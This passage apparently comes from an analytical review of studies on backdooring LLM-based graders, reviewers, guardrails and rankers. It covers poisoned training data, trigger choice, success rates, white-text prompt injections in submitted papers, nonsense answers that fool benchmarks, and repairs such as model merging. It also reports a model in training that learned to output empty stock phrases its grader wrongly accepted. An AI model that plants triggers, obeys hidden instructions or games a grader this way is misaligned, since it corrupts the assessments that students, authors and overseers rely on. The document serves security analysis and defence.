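To backdoor a grader, an attacker only has to teach it when to give a score that it already gives to good work, whereas a backdoored software agent has to learn to write a whole command that it would never normally write. The poisoned training examples are also easy to make, because a dishonest annotator who has put the trigger in an answer needs to change only one digit, the score.

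A wrong score is hard to spot because graders without a backdoor also disagree with each other. In the main experiment, the untampered grader gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time, so a single undeserved 5 would look like ordinary disagreement.

Delivering the trigger is also easy, because submitters write the text that the grader reads. Someone attacking a coding agent has to get a file in front of it, whereas a student can put the trigger in an essay and hand it in. The trigger can also go in the question or the rubric. With full control of the training data, Tong and colleagues got the top score for 93.8% of answers when the trigger was in the answer, 67.5% when it was in the rubric and 60% when it was in the question. A cheat would gain little from a trigger in the question or rubric, since it would raise everyone's score, but somebody could use one to make an exam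 or a benchmark useless.

### Three levels of access

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 100,000 answers already scored from 1 to 5. They then trained another model, based on Llama 3, to begin every answer with the trigger. This model represented the attacker's entry in a chatbot contest, and it answered 80 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, a standard chatbot test. GPT-4o-mini rated these answers 1.6 to 1.7 on average, so they did not deserve high scores.

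In the main tests, 10% of the grader's training data was poisoned. The trigger was a rare word, a style of writing or a type of sentence structure, and the attacker had one of three levels of access:

- **Minimal access:** the attacker writes texts but controls neither their scores nor which of them enter the training set, like somebody who puts pages on the web.
- **Partial access:** the attacker also sets the scores, like a dishonest annotator.
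- **Full access:** the attacker also chooses which examples to poison, like somebody who trains a grader and publishes its weights.

| Access | Trigger | Mean score, before and after | Top scores, before and after | Clean accuracy after (42.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rare word | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.3% | 55.0% |
| Minimal | Style | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% → 0% | 47.5% |
| Minimal | Sentence structure | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 51.2% |
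| Partial | Rare word | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Partial | Style | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Partial | Sentence structure | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Full | Rare word | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Full | Style | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Full | Sentence structure | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |

Clean accuracy here is agreement with GPT-4o-mini on answers without the trigger.

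When the attacker had full access and used a rare word as the trigger, the grader gave the top score to 75 of the 80 answers. Given the small sample, the true rate is probably between 86% and 97%. With minimal access, only one answer in 80 got the top score, because the attacker could add the trigger only to texts that would earn a 5 anyway. The quality of those texts already explained their scores, so learning the trigger would have done little to reduce the grader's training error.

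The same reasoning partly explains why full access usually beat partial access. An annotator who poisons examples at random will sometimes add the trigger to an answer that already has a 5, and the grader learns little from it. An attacker with full access can avoid those examples. But only about a fifth of the answers in this dataset already had the top score, which seems too few to explain why the rare word fell from 93.8% with full access to 25% with partial access. The style trigger did better with partial access (85%) than with full access (62.5%), so Tong and colleagues' conclusion that attacks grow stronger with access holds only for the other two triggers.

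### Success rates miss part of the damage

An attack using a password-stealing command either works or fails, but an attack on a grader can partly succeed, which a count of top scores does not capture. With partial access and the rare word, a quarter of the answers got a 5. The overall average was 2.96, so the rest must have averaged about 2.3. That is almost a full point more than the answers had received before poisoning, which could be enough for a student who only needs to pass.

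The weakest attack also raised the average score by about a point, from 1.31 to 2.33, but produced only one top score. This seems to be the source of the paper's claim that web poisoning causes "a 20% score inflation", since one point is 20% of five. The claim applies only to the rare-word trigger, because the other two triggers slightly lowered the score. The measurements also vary a good deal without poisoning. An untampered grader's scores should not depend on how much access an attacker will later have, but its average for the style trigger was 1.55 in one row of the table, 1.77 in another and 2.38 in a third. A gain of one point is not much larger than that variation.

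More runs would have helped. Tong and colleagues write that they averaged their main results over three runs with different random seeds. Yet every success rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 80, which would be unlikely if the three runs had given different results.

### The hidden cost of a natural trigger

A rare word is the easiest trigger for a reader or a filter to notice, so an attacker would prefer a style or a sentence structure. Both worked well under some conditions, but they often damaged the grader. Clean accuracy fell from 42.5% to 25% with the sentence-structure trigger and full access, and to 23.8% with the style trigger and partial access. Random scoring would match GPT-4o-mini 20% of the time. The accuracy figures come from only 80 answers and could easily be off by ten points, but a developer who compared such a grader with an untampered one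 would probably notice a problem.

Tong and colleagues suggest that a sentence-structure trigger interferes with what the grader has learned about other features of syntax. This is plausible because good and bad writing also differ in sentence structure, and a grader that learns to reward one structure regardless of content may misjudge ordinary work that uses it. The rare-word trigger did not cause this problem. Only one of the nine attacks, the rare word with full access, both worked nearly every time and left clean accuracy intact.

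The attack worked on more than one model family. With the rare word and full access, graders built on Qwen and Llama models of similar size gave the top score to 90% and 78.8% of the attacker's answers, respectively, up from almost none. Their clean accuracy did not change.

### What poisoning 1% achieved

An attacker who can alter only 1% of the data can still mount a strong attack, according to the paper, but it reports two different sets of figures for this test. In the results section, the average score rises from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2% of answers get top scores. In the appendix, the average rises from 2.03 to 4.54, and 76.3% of answers get top scores. The abstract's claim that 1% poisoning "triples" the score fits the averages in the results section, but those in the appendix show the score only slightly more than doubling.

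The disagreement over side effects matters more. The results section reports that clean accuracy fell by about 5%, but the appendix shows it falling from 45% to 22.5%, close to the rate for random scoring. If the appendix is right, 1% poisoning was effective but easy to notice.

| Share of training data poisoned | Top scores after poisoning | Clean accuracy after (45% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.3% | 22.5% |
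| 2% | 67.5% | 23.8% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 97.5% | 27.5% |

In these appendix figures, clean accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with the amount of poison, which again suggests that training runs vary a lot. All five tests used a rare word as the trigger and gave the attacker full access. One per cent of this training set is 1,000 examples, which an annotator could supply, but the paper has no 1% results for an attacker with an annotator's access.

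### Pairwise grading

Tong and colleagues also had a pairwise grader compare the attacker's answers with those of Gemma, an open model from Google. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word, its answers won 95% of comparisons, up from 22.5%. In a separate test with 1% poisoning, they won 98.8%.

All the other combinations were weak or counterproductive. With minimal access, the rare word raised the win rate from 18.8% to 31.2%, but with partial access it had no effect. The style and sentence-structure triggers lowered the attacker's win rate at every level of access. With full access, for instance, the sentence-structure trigger lowered it from 21.2% to 6.3%.

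The successful attack also left the grader barely better than chance on ordinary comparisons. Its clean accuracy, measured by agreement with GPT-4o-mini, fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, while choosing at random between the two possible verdicts would score 50%. The paper calls the drop slight, but few developers would deploy a grader that performed this badly.

This weakens one of the paper's most alarming examples, which involves Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Tong and colleagues calculate that an attacker could manipulate a grader trained on the site's data by poisoning 2,400 of its 240,000 questions and 900 of its 90,000 votes. They took the 1% rate from their own experiment and did not train a grader on the Arena's data. The site's ranking comes from human votes, so the attack would affect only somebody who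 trained a model on those votes. Under the paper's classification, a volunteer who writes questions and votes on the answers has partial access, and the pairwise attack failed with that level of access.

### Lowering a rival's score

The same method can make a grader give the lowest score, a 1, to answers that contain the trigger. With full access, the grader gave a 1 to between 96% and 100% of triggered answers, depending on the trigger, and with partial access it did so for between 95% and 97.5%. These rates are higher than those for raising a score. But the untampered grader already gave most of these poor answers a 1, so poisoning with full access added only 15 to 31 percentage points.

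To save computing time, the researchers used the same poor answers for the rival as for the attacker. These answers average 1.5 out of 5, so an attacker would have no reason to sabotage the rival. The experiment does not test sabotage of a rival whose work deserves a 4 or a 5, which is the kind of rival an attacker would want to bring down.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the rival's work. In a contest between chatbots, the rival might build on weights that the attacker has published, which is the situation Tong and colleagues have in mind. With essays or papers, the attacker might find it easier to choose a trigger that the rival will use anyway, such as the name of a laboratory, a school or a method. Kurita and colleagues found that company names worked as triggers in classifiers, so this is a realistic possibility, but the grading experiments did not include such names.

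### A safety classifier and a document ranker

Tong and colleagues also attacked two specialised graders, poisoning 10% of the training data for each. One was a one-billion-parameter guardrail that screens prompts. Poisoning raised the share of unsafe prompts it passed as safe from 45% to 82.9%, but its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%. This is the best-hidden attack in the paper, because an ordinary test would have found no change.

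The starting figure of 45% is strange, though, because a classifier that is right about 92.7% of all prompts can miss 45% of the unsafe ones only if unsafe prompts make up less than about a sixth of the test. Otherwise, the trigger caused errors even in the untampered classifier, or the attack test used harder prompts. The paper does not explain the difference. Whatever the reason, the backdoor added only 38 percentage points to the 45%.

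The other grader was a document ranker. Many chatbots search documents before they answer, and a ranker decides which results they read. The researchers poisoned 20,000 of the 200,000 passages used to train a BERT-based ranker. Across 6,980 search queries, the ranker put the poisoned passage first 96.9% of the time, versus 0.7% in the clean comparison. It remained useful, with its mean reciprocal rank, a score that is higher when the relevant passage appears nearer the top, falling only from 0.226 to 0.205.

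This result is based on far more test cases than the 80 questions used for the other graders, so chance is not a concern. But BERT is a small model by current standards, and it ranks short passages without writing comments. A large language model that reads whole documents and explains its ranking might behave differently.

Several of the paper's headline figures vary from place to place:

| Result | Abstract | Main text | Table of results |
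|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts passed as safe | 89% | 82.9%, 83% and 83.9% | 82.87% |
| Poisoned passage ranked first | 97% | 96% and 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Top scores with 1% poisoning | Not given | 76.4% and 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Mean score with 1% poisoning | "Triples" | 1.4 → 4.6 | 2.03 → 4.54 |

The ranker figures differ only by rounding. Nothing in the paper's results supports the 89% for the guardrail, so 82.9% is the safer figure. *SECURITY IN LLM-AS-A-JUDGE* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on graders, repeats the 83.9% in its discussion and the 89% in its summary table.

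### A reviewer for scientific papers

Li and colleagues tested a longer and harder grading task, reviewing research papers. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to write reviews, using 2,247 papers and their reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The backdoor was meant to make the model recommend a "strong accept" for any paper that contained the trigger, which was either one sentence or a long paragraph of natural-sounding academic prose. They tested the model on 100 other papers.

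The outcome depended on the order of training. When the model first learned to review from honest examples and then received the poisoned ones, the single sentence worked at the following rates:

| Share of training data poisoned | Triggered papers recommended for strong acceptance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 56% |

When the model learned reviewing and the backdoor together, the researchers call the success rate negligible, at "below 0.23 even at 50% poisoning". This presumably means below 23%, since they state clean performance on a scale from 0 to 1. A rate close to 23% would be much lower than 56%, but not negligible.

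They explain the difference by saying that a model does not learn a backdoor if it lacks the underlying skill. The clean results fit this explanation, since the models that learned both at once agreed with GPT-4o's reviews only 21% to 52% of the time, compared with 65% to 85% for those that learned to review first. A model that cannot yet write a coherent review may also be unable to write a coherently biased one. Hu and colleagues similarly found that their agent's backdoor worked better once the model had learned the conversation format.

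The order of training also affects who could carry out the attack. If someone posts dishonest reviews in the hope that a conference will train on them, the model would learn from good and bad reviews together, and the attack mostly failed under that condition. The more successful order requires a separate round of training on data that is up to half poisoned. The attacker most likely to manage that is someone who takes a competent reviewing model, adds the backdoor and publishes the weights.

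### Does the length of a paper protect the reviewer?

Even the highest of these rates is low compared with those in Li and colleagues' restaurant experiment, in which the backdoor makes the model recommend a particular chain. When they poisoned 10% of the data, that backdoor succeeded 82% to 93% of the time, compared with 8% for the reviewer. They suggest that the trigger has little influence on the reviewer's verdict because papers are so long. If they are right, a model that grades long essays would be safer than one that grades short answers.

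They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by varying the length of the papers, but they did vary the length of the trigger. If a short trigger gets lost in a long paper, a paragraph should work better than a sentence, but with half the data poisoned the paragraph did slightly worse, at 51% compared with 56%. With 100 test papers that difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the hypothesis.

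Other differences between the two experiments could also explain the gap. The reviewing model was about twice as large as the restaurant model, and its learning rate was a tenth as high. The researchers also limited training to one million tokens. If a paper and its review take up 10,000 tokens, that is enough for only about 100 papers, ten of them poisoned at the 10% rate. The backdoor may have been weak because the model saw so few examples of it. A simple way to find out would be to train reviewers on full papers and on shortened versions, with the same number of poisoned examples in each.

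### Graders that train other models

Automated graders also include reward models, which score another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Those scores determine which behaviour training encourages, so a backdoor in a reward model could affect every model trained with it. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in this kind of training, cites earlier attacks that needed only 1% to 5% of the data, including one on reward models.

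*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to check for such a backdoor when the trigger is known. The tester takes a question with a better and a worse answer, confirms that the reward model prefers the better one, and then adds the trigger to the question without changing either answer. If the model now prefers the worse answer, the tester counts the backdoor as confirmed. Skipping cases the model already gets wrong is sensible because it keeps ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate. But a single reversal is weak evidence, because any irrelevant text might reverse the model's preference when two answers are almost equally good. The tester should therefore also try harmless additions of the same length.

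### How far do these results carry?

The generative graders in these experiments had between one and 14 billion parameters, but much larger models now do a lot of automated grading. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey and reviewed 45. Larger graders, such as GPT-4o and models with 70 billion parameters or more, appear in the survey only as targets of attacks on finished models, which need no backdoor. The only study it lists of a backdoor planted in a grader is the one by Tong and colleagues. The survey omits the peer-review experiment, for example, and could have missed others because it favoured leading journals and conferences and accepted preprints only from teams with a highly cited author.

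*When AI reviews science* (2026) names training backdoors as a threat to automated peer review. Its experiment gives the reviewing model biased background information during review rather than during training, so it adds no evidence about backdoors.

The best indication that size alone doesn't protect a model comes from a task other than grading. Li and colleagues uploaded their restaurant data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and with 200 poisoned examples, GPT-4o recommended the chain almost every time the trigger appeared. Choosing a restaurant is like choosing the better of two essays in that the attacker only has to shift a choice. Unlike a grader, though, GPT-4o did not have to read a long submission or apply a rubric.

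Poisoning 10% of the training data is easier for some attackers than for others. Someone who publishes a ready-made grader can do it easily because they control all of the data. It is unrealistic for someone who can only put pages on the web, and that attacker did badly even at 10%. An annotator falls between the two. If a university trained a grader on 5,000 marked essays, an annotator who marked 500 of them could poison 10% alone. In the pointwise tests with an annotator's level of access, the attack got top scores for between 10% and 85% of answers, and the most effective trigger badly damaged the grader.

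Tong and colleagues measured their main success rates immediately after planting the backdoor, as Li and colleagues did with the reviewer, but a university that downloaded a grader would probably fine-tune it on its own essays before using it. Both teams tested further training on clean data only as a defence, and it greatly weakened or removed the strongest backdoors. A success rate of 93.8% therefore applies to the grader as the attacker releases it, and the rate that students would encounter could be far lower.

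## What can one attacker gain across many submissions?

A backdoor can still be useful to an attacker after fine-tuning has greatly reduced its success rate, because the attacker plants it once and can then use it on every later submission.

### One cost, many uses

To plant a backdoor, someone has to write the poisoned examples, train a model on them and persuade other people to use it. That work is wasted if nobody downloads the weights. Once the model is in use, the attacker only has to add the trigger to a submission, which takes almost no effort.

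Let F be the cost of planting and c the extra cost of adding the trigger to one submission. Let v be the value of an undeserved top score, p the chance of getting one with the trigger, and q the chance of getting one from an untampered grader. Over n submissions, the attacker's expected gain is:

n[(p − q)v − c] − F

Suppose, using invented figures, that planting the backdoor costs $10,000, a top score is worth $500, and c and q are close to zero. The attacker recovers the cost after 22 submissions at a success rate of 93.8%, after 100 at 20%, and after 286 at 7%. Cutting the rate from 93.8% to 7% means the attacker needs about 13 times as many submissions to break even, but each one after that still adds profit on average. At 7%, a student who submits ten essays a year would need about 29 years to break even, though someone who sold the trigger to other students might do so sooner.

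An attacker can send submissions to more than one institution. Institutions that use the same grader, or build graders on the same base model, may have the same backdoor. Their exposure will differ because each fine-tunes in its own way, but the attacker doesn't need to know in advance where the backdoor survived, since trying each institution takes little effort.

Ordinary grading errors raise some marks and lower others, and they affect whoever happens to write something the grader misjudges, so they partly cancel out over many essays. A backdoor lets people who know the trigger shift marks in the direction they want. Even so, if 20 of 10,000 essays each gained 3.4 points, roughly the largest gain in Tong and colleagues' experiments, the average mark would rise by less than 0.01 points.

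### Twenty weak submissions

Consider one attacker with 20 submissions that all deserve low marks. If each gets the top score with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker can expect 20p top scores. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

| Success rate | Expected top scores out of 20 | Chance of at least one | Submissions needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.8% | 18.8 | Almost 100% | 2 |
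| 20% | 4 | 99% | 14 |
| 7% | 1.4 | 77% | 42 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 299 |

Tong and colleagues measured the first rate on their grader at release. The next two come from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents after fine-tuning, and the last is there for comparison.

A developer who saw the rate fall from 93.8% to 7% could reasonably report that fine-tuning had nearly removed the backdoor. But for an attacker who makes 20 submissions and needs only one success, the chance has fallen by less than a quarter. An attacker who needs many successes is much worse off. Even at a success rate of 20% per submission, the chance of getting at least ten top scores out of 20 is about 0.3%.

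The 20% and 7% figures come from coding agents, and a backdoor in a grader might fade more or less. Fine-tuning on marked essays includes many weak essays with low marks, which could directly counteract a backdoor that gives weak work high marks. The nearest figure for a grader is the 6.25% (five of 80 answers) that Tong and colleagues found after fine-tuning their grader on clean data.

The table also assumes that an untampered grader would never give these submissions a top score. In one of Tong and colleagues' tests, an untampered grader did so 13.8% of the time. At that rate, someone with 20 weak submissions would have a 95% chance of at least one top score without a backdoor, and a 7% backdoor would add little to that chance.

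### When submissions succeed or fail together

The expected number of top scores is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the chance of getting at least one top score depends on independence. For example, the 20 submissions might fall into groups whose members are so similar that the backdoor works on all of them or on none.

| How the 20 submissions behave | Chance of at least one top score at 20% | At 7% |
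|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99% | 77% |
| Five groups of four | 67% | 30% |
| One group of 20 | 20% | 7% |

Twenty answers to the same exam question could be close to the bottom row, and 20 papers on different subjects are probably nearer the top. Zhan and colleagues' tests don't show which row fits their coding agents.

An attacker who sees the marks can also learn from them. For example, if the trigger works in short essays but not in long ones, the attacker can raise the success rate by keeping later submissions short. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, their survey of 230 publications and institutional records, that a one-off test of an AI reviewer can overstate its reliability once authors can query it and adapt. But each extra submission also gives an audit another chance to catch the attacker, a risk that matters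 most to people with a reputation or a degree to lose.

### Conferences, where graders mostly advise

A single success at a scientific conference is valuable because one accepted paper can help a career. Writing twenty weak papers used to take a lot of work, but AI tools have made it easier. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from about 15,000 the year before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

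In the largest official use of AI reviewing so far, all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. A backdoor in the underlying OpenAI model could have affected every paper.

However, AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) told authors that the system would give no scores or recommendations and that only people would make the decisions. AAAI's announcement of the pilot also ruled out numerical ratings and automated decisions. The FAQ added that authors could not try out their papers on the system before submitting, which removed the easiest way to find out whether a trigger works.

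A backdoor that forces a top score would have had no score to change in that system. It would have had to make the written review more favorable, and that review would then have had to persuade someone. In a voluntary survey by Biswas and colleagues, 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 55.6% disagreed. If we assume, very generously to the attacker, that each such change turned a rejection into an acceptance, a backdoor that worked 20% of the time would succeed on 2.8% of papers (0.20 × 0.138), or about one in 36.

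Two other large machine-learning conferences also keep the decision with people. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work unaided or to have the option of consulting a language model, with varying amounts of guidance on how to use it. It also offered authors a Google AI tool that comments on their papers, but it does not show those comments to reviewers or use the tool in reviewing. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), ICML 2026 put each reviewer under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews.

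These rules describe what reviewers agreed to do, but some reviewers paste a paper into a chatbot and submit its output. In those cases, the model may in effect make the decision, without the safeguards of an official system.

### Essays, leaderboards and reward models

The value of a backdoor for an essay depends first on whether a teacher confirms the mark. If the grader's mark stands, a student with 20 pieces of coursework could expect about four undeserved top marks at a 20% success rate, though each would count for little towards the final grade. A final exam counts for far more, but the student sits it once, so the chance of success is 20%. If 20 students shared the trigger, about four could expect to benefit, but the more people who know it, the sooner somebody reports it.

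On a leaderboard that ranks language models, the grader often decides alone. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, puts 805 questions to each model, and a grader picks the better of its answer and a reference model's. The score is the share of comparisons won. One lucky verdict among 805 is worthless here, so the attacker needs a rate high enough to move the average. If a model would honestly win a share w of its comparisons, and the trigger turns a share p of its losses into wins, its new win rate is:

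w + p(1 − w)

A model with a true win rate of 45% would reach 56% with a backdoor that works 20% of the time, and 49% with one that works 7% of the time. In October 2024 the best verified model on AlpacaEval had a raw win rate of 51.3%, so only the stronger backdoor would have put this model in first place. AlpacaEval used a version of GPT-4 as its grader, which few attackers could tamper with, but a leaderboard that relied on a downloaded grader would be easier to attack.

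A trigger that rarely works may be most dangerous when the grader supplies the reward for training another model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup in which the grader compares an answer with a reference solution and replies yes or no, and a yes becomes the reward. A training run needs a great many of these verdicts, and no person reviews each one. If a model solves 5% of its hardest problems, a trigger that works even 7% of the time earns more reward on those problems than honest work does, and training will make the model use it more.

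The trained model first has to produce the trigger, which is unlikely if the trigger is an obscure word. The attacker would probably also have to tamper with that model or its data, as Tong and colleagues did with their chatbot. But a model can also find an untampered grader's weak points without any help. In one of Zhao and colleagues' training runs, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only a stock phrase for introducing a solution, because the grader kept marking these empty answers correct.

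### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

People have already tried to cheat AI reviewers without tampering with their training. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Authors typically wrote the instructions in white text on a white background, which human readers cannot see but a language model processes like any other text. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the journal Nature then independently found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

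*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) also found 18 papers with hidden instructions on the preprint site arXiv and sorted the instructions into four types, from a bare request for praise to a detailed scheme for judging the paper. It rejects the possible defence that the instructions were traps for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI, because they consistently favoured their own authors, and a trap needs only a harmless telltale sign. Eighteen is probably an undercount, because the search looked for known phrases in public preprints, and authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit and delete it from the one they post publicly.

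The organisers of ICML 2025 learned about hidden requests for favourable reviews after they had decided which papers to accept. ICML's *Publication Ethics* page, updated that July, calls these requests scientific misconduct, even though the conference had banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews. It compares them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and reported the authors to the conference's board, but did not reject the papers because the meeting was about a week away.

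A year later, ICML used the same technique against dishonest reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues, who organised the 2026 conference, hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The check caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result.

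The check was easy to evade and publicly known for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught only the most careless reviewers. It still shows that an author's hidden text would have reached a language model in hundreds of cases where the rules prohibited using one.

In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This counts against Tong and colleagues' view that providers quickly patch such attacks. But the instruction was only to add two harmless phrases, and a model that obeys it might still resist an instruction to praise a bad paper, so the 80% figure does not measure how often cheating would succeed.

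NeurIPS adopted a similar check for 2026, which one reviewer at first mistook for cheating by a paper's authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had converted the paper to another file format, which made the hidden instruction visible. He initially rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online.

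### Answers that mean nothing and score well

Some attacks exploit a grader's existing errors, making those errors much less random than ordinary mistakes. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three automatic benchmarks with a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, answers that only asked for a high score won less than 1% of comparisons. An answer that imitated the layout of the grading form, so that the grader misidentified what it was judging, won 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length. An automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5%.

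| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues ran the search on a public set of questions, so keeping the benchmark's own questions secret would not have stopped them. Their grader was a GPT-4 model from 2023, and the same answer might not work on a newer one. Anyone who read the submission would have seen that it was nonsense.

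Zhao and colleagues studied empty answers, which are simpler still. After the failed training run, they tried ten of them, including single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on several graders. On one set of questions from many subjects, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model marked the empty answers correct 66.2% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted 10.4%, and Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 each accepted less than 1%. Larger models were not reliably safer, and neither asking the grader to reason first nor taking a majority vote over several verdicts reliably helped.

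The GPT-4o figure is higher than the 7% residual rate in the 20-submission example, so over 20 independent attempts an empty answer would have an 89% chance of fooling GPT-4o at least once, compared with 77% for the backdoor. The tasks differ, since success means a "yes" from one grader and the top score out of five from the other. Still, a backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened this much may be less useful to an attacker than the flaws a grader already has.

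Zhao and colleagues could repair this weakness because they knew what it looked like. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained graders rejected nearly all the empty answers and still agreed closely with human judges. On one benchmark, however, the larger of the two retrained graders accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time, although the paper describes the remaining error rate as near zero. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

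A commercial grader resisted attacks better, though not completely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, attacked the grading service on Alibaba's PAI platform through its public interface. Conventional attacks failed, but one that combined automatically optimised text with a long added ending changed the verdict. They reported the flaw to Alibaba.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer with text that looks normal. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested this on 100 papers by rewording the abstract and leaving the science unchanged. The attack succeeded more than half the time when the first AI review had recommended rejection. Wang and colleagues caution that such a result shows sensitivity to wording, but is not enough to distinguish manipulation from clearer writing or to show that a conference's decision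 would change.

### Why would anyone bother with a backdoor?

| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Secrecy | Who can use it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | High once, then almost nothing | The trigger can look like ordinary writing | Only people who know the trigger | Hard, because the defender doesn't know what to train against |
| Hidden instruction | Almost nothing | A text search or a change of file format can expose it | Anyone | Remove text that a reader cannot see |
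| Meaningless answer | Small, sometimes with an automated search | Obvious to anyone who reads it | Anyone who knows of the flaw | Train the grader on similar answers marked as wrong |
| Reworded abstract | Small | Looks like normal editing | Anyone | Hard, because good editing also changes the wording |

Most cheats are better off with easier attacks. A backdoor is worth the effort mainly for someone who can use it many times, or who needs to get past human readers as well as the automated grader. It is also harder to prove. An author caught with hidden white text asking for praise has little defence, but an unusual phrase in an essay is evidence of cheating only if somebody can show that the grader responds to it.

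Exclusivity matters most in a contest. If every author hides the same instruction in their paper, no paper gains on the others, and the organisers soon notice. A secret trigger helps only its owner, and the advantage can last as long as the owner tells no one and the institution uses the same grader. Selling the trigger lets more submissions benefit from the work of planting it, but reduces the owner's advantage.

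There appears to be no public report of a backdoored grader in real use. Wang and colleagues write that manipulation of AI reviewers has been observed in practice and reproduced in tests, but the methods they list, such as hidden instructions, flattering presentation and repeated revision based on an AI reviewer's feedback, all alter the submission rather than the grader's training.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Journalists found the hidden instructions by searching public papers for a few obvious phrases, but nobody can search that way for a trigger only the attacker knows. But attackers who can already fool many graders with a line of white text have had little reason to spend months on a harder attack.

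## How can a grader be cleaned and a grading process protected?

An institution that distrusts its grader can try to remove any backdoor from the model, or it can organise the marking so that a backdoored grader does little harm. The studies below measure how well repairs to models work, so the case for changing the marking procedure is based mostly on arithmetic.

### Three repairs for the same grader

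Tong and colleagues tested three repairs against their strongest attack, in which the attacker had full access to the training data and used a rare word as the trigger. The first was adding five worked examples of careful grading to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. The second was fine-tuning the grader further on clean data. The third was model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model.

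| Repair | Answers given the top score | Mean score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
| Further fine-tuning | 6.25% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Merging | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |
| Grader before poisoning | 0% | 1.51 | 42.5% |

Merging brought the scores almost back to those of the unpoisoned grader. Clean accuracy rose from 45% to 53.8%, a difference of seven answers out of 80 that could be chance. None of the 80 answers received a top score, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent submissions would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

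After further fine-tuning, only five of the 80 answers (6.25%) still got a 5, but the other 75 averaged about 2.6, roughly a point more than such answers received before poisoning. The fine-tuning probably didn't make the grader more generous in general, because the same repair brought the mean down to 1.49 when the attacker had only an annotator's access. So a student who needs only a pass could still benefit from the trigger.

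The worked examples were the weakest repair. In pairwise grading, they raised clean accuracy from 53.8% to 85%, but the attacker's answers still won 93.8% of comparisons, down from 95%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

Merging also did worse in pairwise grading, where it cut the attacker's win rate from 95% to 58.8%. An unpoisoned grader preferred the same answers only 22.5% of the time. The paper's claim that merging reduces the attack success rate to nearly 0% therefore holds only for pointwise grading. All these tests used the rare word as the trigger, so they don't show whether the repairs work when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, which a human reader is less likely to notice.

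### Why averaging weights dilutes a backdoor

Let w₀ be the weights of the base model, and let a and b be the changes that fine-tuning made to produce two graders. The weights of the merged grader are:

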